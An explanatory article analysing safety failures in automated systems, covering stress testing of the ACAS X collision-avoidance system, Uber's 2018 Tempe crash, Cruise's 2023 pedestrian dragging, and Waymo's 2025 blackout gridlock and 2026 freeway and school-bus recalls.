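For ACAS X, the failure is a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator contains complicated models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the learner picks seeds for the simulator's random-number generators instead of setting every detail. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one found. For example, a near collision that needs one 1-in-1,000 event scores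 −6.9, while one that needs three separate 1-in-20 events has a probability of 1 in 8,000 and scores −9.0.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how a team applied the method to several ACAS X prototypes for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The team searched for the most likely near collisions involving two or three aircraft and reported its findings to the developers, to guide their work and help them assess the risk. It also ran a search comparing ACAS X with TCAS. The comparison is useful because some encounters may leave no safe manoeuvre, while a near collision that occurs only with the new system points to something the developers could fix.

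The search ranks failures by the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator makes slow pilot responses too rare, failures that involve them will rank too low. The search also finds the most likely ways to fail but doesn't measure how often failure occurs, so the developers still needed the risk ratio.

### ACAS X in service and on drones

By 2018, ACAS X had been accepted as the next international standard for aircraft collision avoidance, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, also went through two major rounds of scripted flight tests and a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) calls that evaluation a key step before deployment. It adds that scripted flights help improve a design but cannot show that the design meets strict safety requirements.

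MGHPCC's *ACAS X* lists three other versions: ACAS Xu for large drones, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and urban air taxis. Drones need their own tables because some climb much more slowly than airliners. They also need other sensors to detect aircraft without transponders. Airliners with ACAS Xa fly alongside others that still use TCAS, so ACAS Xa uses the same radio messages as TCAS to ensure that two aircraft do not both climb.

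### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's own automated driving system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 70 km/h when Elaine Herzberg pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

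The last column of the table is calculated from the speeds and distances in that report. It gives the constant braking that would have stopped the car before it reached her, if the braking had started at once.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action | Braking needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path | 2.0 |
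| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it | 6.8 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; action suppression begins | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually | 46 (impossible) |

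The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason.

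If the danger remained after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed a false alarm, or whether the cars had braked at all.

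### What suppression, perception and supervision each contributed

When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Stopping in time would have required a deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which was above the system's limit but below the 9.0 m/s² average that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision. Braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. Both estimates assume that the brakes act instantly. If the braking had built up at only 5 m/s² per second, the impact speed would have been roughly 50 to 55 km/h. By the end of the suppression, even full braking could have reduced the impact speed only to about 58 km/h.

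Removing the suppression alone would have made little difference. The system could not have avoided the collision within its braking limits, so it would have immediately sounded the alarm and begun slowing the car gradually. The operator would have heard the alarm a second earlier, at about the time she looked up. To lessen the impact substantially, Uber would also have had to let the car brake hard when it could not avoid a collision.

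The perception faults caused a much longer delay. If the system had predicted Herzberg's path when it first detected her, braking at about 2 m/s² would have stopped the car, and neither the suppression nor the limits would have applied. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact.

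An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB found that she had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. But she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

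Uber had weakened this supervision in autumn 2017 by reducing the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its managers checked videos of the operators infrequently, usually after a report of a possible violation, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. Uber therefore had evidence that operators did not always watch the road, but it still made them the main protection in an emergency.

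Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Slowing the car helped partly because it gave her time to walk clear. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they show the best that Volvo's system could have done.

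### A finite cost and a fixed delay

ACAS X also waits for better evidence, but only while its model gives waiting a lower penalty than alerting. Uber's rule imposed the same one-second delay however little time remained, and in Tempe the delay took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design in effect gave hard braking an infinite penalty during that second, and gave hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact an infinite penalty at any time. If Uber had instead treated a false emergency stop as one-thousandth as bad as a pedestrian's death, the car should have braked whenever braking reduced the probability of killing someone by more than 0.1 percentage points.

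ACAS X also bans a second reversal outright, although an encounter could arise in which a second reversal was the only way to avoid a collision. Its developers added the ban after seeing repeated reversals in simulation, and they measured the collision risk of every version. The NTSB, by contrast, found that Uber's testing division had inadequate procedures for assessing risk.

ACAS X backs up air traffic controllers and pilots, and it gives the crew a spoken instruction while there is still time to act. Uber instead relied on a human operator to back up its software, and the car did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

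ACAS X's developers had some advantages, including records from decades of work on TCAS and an existing system to compare theirs with. But Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times along the test route where Herzberg died, and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. A simulated search that varied where and how fast a pedestrian crossed, as Volvo's 20 runs later did, could have shown Uber's engineers that the system erased the evidence of a pedestrian's movement each time it changed her classification.

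## Stopping as the default in Cruise's 2023 crash and Waymo's 2025 blackout

Unlike Uber's test car, which had an operator to fall back on, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so it has to rely on its default safe response, which is to stop, pull over or ask a remote worker. Engineers and regulators call the state the car should reach a minimal risk condition. California defines this as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts automatically when its driving system fails, or when a human driver does not take over on request. The definition is quoted in one of two crash reports made public by Cruise (2024), General Motors' driverless-taxi company.

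Stopping seems safe because a stationary car cannot drive into anyone, and it gives a person time to work out what the software could not. Pulling over also takes the car out of the way of traffic behind it. Remote workers generally give the car guidance or approve what it proposes to do, rather than steering it, as US Senator Markey (2026) explains in a letter to the road-safety regulator.

Cruise graded faults from 1 to 5. With the two mildest, the car kept driving. The other three led to a stop.

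| Grade | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A fault puts the car's ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system has failed | Slows gradually and steers clear of high-risk places such as junctions |
| 5 | The whole main driving system has failed | Stops quickly in its lane |

In each case the car parks, turns on its hazard lights and waits for a field team to fetch it. The worse the fault, the fewer places the car can stop, and a grade 5 stop may leave it blocking a lane.

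In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car is supposed to reach one without human help. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that waits for a remote worker by simply pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not.

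### Where a car stops, and how many stop at once

In the drive-or-park inequality, S stood for the harm of stopping. A designer who gives S a single value will get it wrong, because the harm depends on where the vehicle stops.

The harm of stopping also depends on what other cars are doing. Suppose a street has two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 800 cars an hour, and 700 cars an hour use the street. If one driverless taxi stops, all the traffic can still pass in the other lane, but a second taxi stopping beside it would block the street. An engineer who measured the harm only from isolated stops would have found almost none and missed the effect of the second car.

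### The crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light at Market Street in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her. The engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reconstructed what followed. The table gives times in seconds from when the Cruise car hit her.

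| Time (s) | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 29 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
| 0 | Its front bumper hits her, and its software records a side impact | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
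| 1.78 | It stops, for less than a tenth of a second | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and begins an immediate stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 6 m further on | 0 |

The car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly until they collided. It checked whether either would enter its own path, but did not plan for the two hitting each other. The planner that froze in crowds had a similar gap because it predicted each person's path separately.

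Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken about another second. Exponent also suggested that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake request at least 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent did not calculate how much a later request would have reduced the force of the impact.

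### Why the car set off again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision according to how likely the collision was to have injured someone. It estimated this partly from which side of the car had been hit. A frontal impact with the pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led to a milder response, in which the car looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane.

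The software located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. The laser sensors supplying this record detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

A second error followed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the milder response was meant to take it, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had further to go.

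The car used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether it could safely move. A person is less likely to end up under the car in a side impact, but safe movement depended on whether anyone was actually there. A camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

A check on the car's own condition finally stopped it. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a fault. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the company's dealings with regulators, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that this was fortunate. The cars' programming could otherwise have had them travel up to 30 m or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

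A remote worker could not have prevented the dragging, which ended within nine seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one worker saw and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over, but Quinn Emanuel could not verify either statement. Emergency crews later told the remote worker several times to keep the car where it was.

A simple calculation supports staying put after such a crash. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone can look under the car, moving is better only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Cruise's software had no basis for putting the probability that low, because the car had just hit something that was not a vehicle, and the software treated all such objects as possible pedestrians. In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not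 have driven on without investigating.

### Whether complaints about blocked streets shaped the pullover

Cruise had reasons to avoid leaving its cars stopped in the road. Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in summer 2022, and accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles. In July 2023, Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* quoted the president of San Francisco's police union, who complained that driverless cars blocked officers' access and did not move when officers demanded it.

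The public record does not show that the complaints led Cruise to favour pulling over, or that this preference is why the car dragged the pedestrian. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the purpose of the manoeuvre and the reasons for its rules on where a car could stop, but Cruise blacked out most of the passage about them. The only purpose still legible is to move the car away from active traffic, if possible. Stanford CIS (2024) also remarked on how heavily Cruise had redacted the technical analysis.

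Pulling over also has a safety benefit, since another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a live lane. Cruise could have adopted the rule for that reason before anyone complained.

### What the crash cost Cruise

Early in the afternoon after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The fleet kept carrying passengers with the same rule for pulling over.

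More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its main regulators that morning. The staff giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then answer questions. The internet connection was poor, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

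Some employees recalled telling the California department that the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the low-risk state the car had been trying to reach the whole time it was dragging the woman. Quinn Emanuel pointed out that this description would not have revealed that a person was under the car. Two weeks later, Cruise used the same term in a written answer to another state regulator. The answer again left out the dragging, although Cruise also sent the video.

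On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the cars' behaviour raised safety concerns and Cruise had not disclosed the second movement. Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and it did not interview the regulators.

Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. It said that its new software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Cruise also offered $75,000 to settle one California regulator's case, and promised to report more about its collisions and minimal risk conditions.

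### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Cruise's 2023 crash suggests that a self-driving car should stay where it is when its software is uncertain. During the 2025 blackout in the same city, Waymo's cars did this and added to a traffic jam.

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, a failure on the utility PG&E's network cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police directed traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes what happened to the company's driverless taxis.

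Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then goes in turn. But a car may sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. During the blackout, many cars sent these requests at about the same time, which created a backlog, and the cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

Smith described images of Waymo's cars apparently stopped in junctions and live traffic lanes, with some blocking others. He wrote that the outage might have cut the wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the remote workers suggested, or Waymo might have handled an excess of requests badly. Waymo later reported slow responses, which best fits the last explanation. Its account leaves unclear whether the company had too few workers or a poor system for assigning requests to them.

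Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so that they would not obstruct emergency vehicles.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is good evidence that they could handle such junctions, but little evidence about the jam, because the figure includes only completed crossings. If 1% of those crossings had needed a confirmation, remote workers would have had about 70 requests to answer, and if 20% had, about 1,400. Waymo does not report that share, how many cars stopped, or how long they waited.

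Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. That is plausible, since a third of the city had lost power, but without the company's figures, outsiders can't tell how much its cars added to the gridlock.

### How the requests pile up

A backlog of requests can form quickly. Suppose cars send 60 requests a minute and remote workers can answer 40. The queue grows by 20 a minute, so after 30 minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes (600/40).

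Over that half-hour, cars send 1,800 requests and wait an average of 7.5 minutes for each one. They stand still for a total of 225 hours, perhaps much of it in traffic lanes.

| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | none |
| 40 | 0 | none |
| 44 | 120 | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| 80 | 1,200 | 30 minutes |

With 20 requests a minute on an ordinary day, the company would have twice the staff it needed, and its managers could reasonably think the system was safe. Nothing goes wrong until demand passes 40. (Real requests arrive irregularly, so short queues would form a little earlier.)

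The backlog also lasts longer than the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, workers can answer only 10 more a minute than arrive, so clearing the 600 waiting cars takes an hour.

Stopped cars can make the surge worse, because a taxi blocked by another may also send a request for help. If every 20 waiting cars caused one extra request a minute, the 600 waiting cars would add 30 requests a minute to the original 60.

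The order in which workers answer requests also matters. If ten taxis are stuck behind an eleventh that requested help last, workers who take requests in order will answer ten cars that cannot move before they reach the one that could free them all. Smith notes that this is difficult to sort out for a company whose software treats each car as independent.

A company can staff for average demand only if its cars get into difficulty at different times, and a power cut puts them all in difficulty at once. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote workers and retrieval crews, lost communications, and roads blocked by automated cars. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies, but the government has since disbanded the committee.

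Waymo could prevent the queue in the example by hiring 50% more workers or by cutting requests by a third. It has chosen to cut requests. Its software update sends every car information about a regional power cut, so that the car can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". This makes sense because one power cut affects many junctions, and the cars had been requesting human confirmation at each one separately.

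### Remote staffing and blocked fire engines

Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for a real fleet. They would need to know how many cars it has, how often each requests help and how long an answer takes. In February 2026 Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, and all of them refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene. He also found that their practices differed widely, including where the workers were based, what qualifications they had and how much delay the connection could have. He accepts that remote workers may make the cars safer, but asked NHTSA to investigate.

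Complaints about blocked streets have continued. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites local reports that in late May 2026 a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

In a letter to the developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" over several months of cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, driving into active emergency scenes, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency and said that emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". It noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

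NHTSA told the developers to focus on the problem and said it would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the agency specified no penalties, though NHTSA wrote in its letter that it would continue to use its enforcement powers.

The letter names no company and gives no count of incidents, so it does not show whether the cars are getting worse or there are more of them. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reports that emergency service leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". Firefighters and police officers are well placed to notice a decline, but confirming it would require a rate, such as the number of emergency vehicles blocked per million kilometres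 driven.

### When it is worth asking

Waymo defends its confirmation checks as a precaution from its early deployment and says they worked during smaller outages. Both claims are believable, because a check's usefulness depends on how long it takes to get an answer.

Suppose a check at a dark junction prevents one crash in every 50,000 crossings, and the average crash does $200,000 of harm. Each check is then worth $4. Suppose also that the waiting car holds up 20 people whose time is worth $18 an hour each, or $6 a minute in total. The check is worthwhile if the answer takes 10 seconds, which costs $1, but not if it takes 15 minutes, which costs $90. The break-even point is 40 seconds.

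These numbers are invented, but they suggest a better rule than always waiting for permission. A car could request permission well before it reaches the junction. If no answer came within a set time, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop or pull over where it blocks nobody. A company could also automatically reduce the number of requests as the queue grows. Any of these changes would make the car's decision account for the disruption that waiting causes, which Waymo's original checks apparently did not do.

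Asking remote workers for help less often is also risky. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that treated one of these as a four-way stop could have driven against an officer's signal. Remote workers are most useful at these junctions, but knowing that the power is out does not help a car recognise them. Waymo's account includes no test results for the update.

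The incidents in NHTSA's letter show the same difficulty. They include cars stopping in front of fire engines when they should have kept moving, and driving into emergency scenes when they should have stopped. Waymo's cars later made the second kind of error in freeway work zones too. Making a fleet more decisive everywhere would reduce the first error and probably increase the second. To reduce both, the cars have to recognise their situation and use a different default for each one: staying put after hitting a person, continuing through a dark junction when the way is clear, and getting out of the way of a siren.

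## Waymo's freeway work-zone incursions of 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis began using freeways in November 2025, around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Stopping by default is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street, so a freeway controller needs a higher threshold for stopping. In 2026 the cars repeatedly drove at speed into lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo withdrew them from freeways in May and again in November, when California also barred them.

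### From the first incidents to the ban

Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report defects to NHTSA, the federal regulator. For the autumn, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) summarises later filings, and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) gives California's dates.

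| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | In Phoenix, one incident of driving past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Five more such incidents in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to install corrected software |
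| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
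| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo owns all these cars, so a recall mainly means changing their software. Sources disagree about when the cars returned to freeways after the May withdrawal. Waymo told the regulator that it began returning them on 25 June, while Freedom Bunker (2026) reports a return starting in Phoenix on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but neither source explains the difference.

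*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes largely isolated. They were rare, given that Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week on all roads, but they were also clustered. The filings describe 24 incidents in closed lanes, and if the eight in the autumn include the three on Route 101, as the dates suggest, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, every car that follows can do the same, whereas when a human driver misses a sign, the next driver usually sees it. Many Waymo cars also failed together in December 2025, when a single power cut stopped them.

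### How avoiding a hazard can lead into a closed lane

In the June filing, Waymo attributed the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a failure to recognise the work zone, or both. It did not identify the other hazards, but a rear-end collision is an obvious possibility. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop from 105 km/h, compared with about 25 m from 40 km/h. A designer therefore has good reason to set a high penalty for stopping or braking hard on a freeway.

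An example with invented numbers shows how that penalty could send a car between the cones. The car is driving beside a closed lane when the traffic ahead slows sharply. If the car brakes hard, there is a 1% chance that the vehicle behind will hit it. If it steers into the closed lane, which is empty as far as its sensors reach, the predicted chance of a crash is only 0.1%. With the harm of a crash set at 100, the expected harm is 1 for braking and 0.1 for steering.

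The designer adds a penalty, W, for entering a closed lane, because there may be workers beyond the range of the sensors. The car can apply that penalty only as far as it recognises the closure. If it estimates the probability that the lane is closed at q, it steers between the cones when

0.1 + qW < 1

or q < 0.9/W.

| Penalty for entering a closed lane, W | The car enters if its estimate that the lane is closed is below |
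|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

If entering a closed lane has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a worker, and the designer assigns a death a penalty of 10,000, then W, the penalty for entering, should be 10. A car with W = 2 that estimates a 40% chance that the lane is closed drives in because its penalty is too low. A car with W = 10 that estimates only a 5% chance drives in because its perception is poor. Both cars follow the same path, so a video of the incident cannot show which fault caused it.

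Raising W alone makes unnecessary hard braking more likely. At W = 100, the car brakes hard if it estimates even a 1% chance that the lane is closed, so a few cones that have fallen off a lorry could cause a rear-end crash. If the car recognises a closure early, it can stop without braking hard. At 105 km/h, it can stop within about 210 m by braking at a gentle 2 m/s².

A bias against stopping can also keep the car moving once it is in the closed lane. A passenger told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that his taxi sped up in a work zone in May, despite the signs and lights and police in the distance. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential area.

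### What the public record supports

The evidence that the software had the wrong priorities comes mainly from Waymo, which named them as a possible cause of the seven Bay Area incursions. In the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on 2 July, Waymo wrote that its remedy, new software, would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards". The company probably would not have changed the priorities if it thought they were sound. But it is unclear from the filing how many of the seven cars recognised the closure and drove in anyway.

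A recall over flooded roads provides similar evidence. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted on 6 May, that on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. Since the car had detected the hazard, failed detection cannot be the whole explanation. Either a penalty for stopping at speed or an underestimate of the water's depth would produce this behaviour.

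The evidence for failed perception is clearer in Phoenix, where Waymo reported that its cars did not recognise the ramp-closure signs. Waymo did not mention priorities in connection with those six incidents. Perception also seems to have failed in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, cites Carscoops on the November filings and reports that the eight cars failed to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

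On Interstate 280, the cars' weakness may have been in interpreting how police direct traffic. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, which Hogan describes from experience in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, holding traffic back while a crew clears the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that autonomous cars struggle with the social part.

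Freedom Bunker describes a video in which the Waymo speeds past stopped traffic and tries to get round the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles. The video does not show how the software classified the patrol cars. It may have treated them as slow traffic to overtake, or it may have recognised them as police and given too little weight to staying behind them.

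The second November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and its cause is better documented. Tiền Phong reports that in May a Waymo car correctly recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car moved off without a new signal and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not adequately retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Uber's test car in Tempe similarly discarded evidence it had already gathered.

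Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a federal report on what was probably the same crash, which happened in Austin, Texas, in May 2026, at 13 km/h and with no reported injuries. Waymo knows of no other collision from this cause, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company finished correcting the software on 6 November. The car's software interpreted the signal correctly but did not retain it, so training it to recognise more signals would not have helped.

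### The school-bus recall

A December 2025 recall is a clearer example of conflicting priorities, because Waymo traced the failure behind it to a particular software release. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Some of Waymo's cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the signals were still active.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and move to clear the path. Clearing the path was a reasonable aim, but it should never have overridden the requirement to stay stopped while children might be crossing.

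These features caused no such trouble until the release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software more readily classified a car as blocking someone. Waymo did not say whether the new predictions were wrong. A car waiting for a school bus may really be in the bus's way, but it should still wait. Experiments by Pan and colleagues revealed a similar hazard, in which a flaw in the objective does little harm until another part of the controller changes.

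Waymo identified the fault in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November it installed an update so that the cars no longer prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. It then recalled 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update that Waymo said had fixed the problem. In one, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

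In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had failed. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction. The priority conflict may have persisted, or the cars may also have been passing buses for some other reason, such as failing to see the stop arm. Waymo's filing establishes the cause of some of the incidents, and nobody has published a cause for the rest.

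### Reports of more assertive driving

A shift towards assertive driving could in principle explain both sets of failures, since in both the cars kept going when they should have held back. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its driving software more aggressive so that the cars would drive confidently, and says this may have led to rasher behaviour. The article does not name the original report, quote the company or connect the change to the freeway incidents. It is therefore weak evidence that Waymo made this change, and no evidence that such a change caused the incursions.

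Waymo has announced one change in this direction, an update after the December 2025 blackout that lets its cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The update came months after the school-bus failures began, so it cannot have caused them, and it concerned traffic lights, which freeways do not have.

Neither the June filing nor the school-bus filing mentions assertive driving. The school-bus failure does not fit that description well, because those cars moved off to make way for someone else. The seven cars in the Bay Area fit it a little better, but steering between cones to avoid a hazard could equally come from too much caution.

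Waymo's release history could help show whether more assertive driving software caused the incursions. If the company made its cars more assertive on a known date, engineers could rerun the approach to each closure with the software from before and after the change. If only the later version entered the closed lanes, the change would be the likely cause.

### Why the June correction did not hold

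Waymo had installed the June remedy in every driverless car by 29 June. Besides changing the priorities, the remedy was meant to help the cars recognise work zones better and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance, and made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one.

Much of this depends on the car recognising the work zone. In the example above, the penalty that affects the car's choice is qW. If q is close to zero because the software has missed the cones, even a very large W has little effect, and the car does not slow down either. The eight autumn cars reportedly failed to identify the closed lanes, which fits this explanation, but Waymo has not published a full analysis of why the remedy failed.

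The improved response to emergency vehicles had the same limitation. Waymo wrote that it applied when the car detected it might be in a construction zone. Police on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic so that someone could clear debris, and there may have been nothing there that looked like roadworks. If so, the improvement would not have taken effect.

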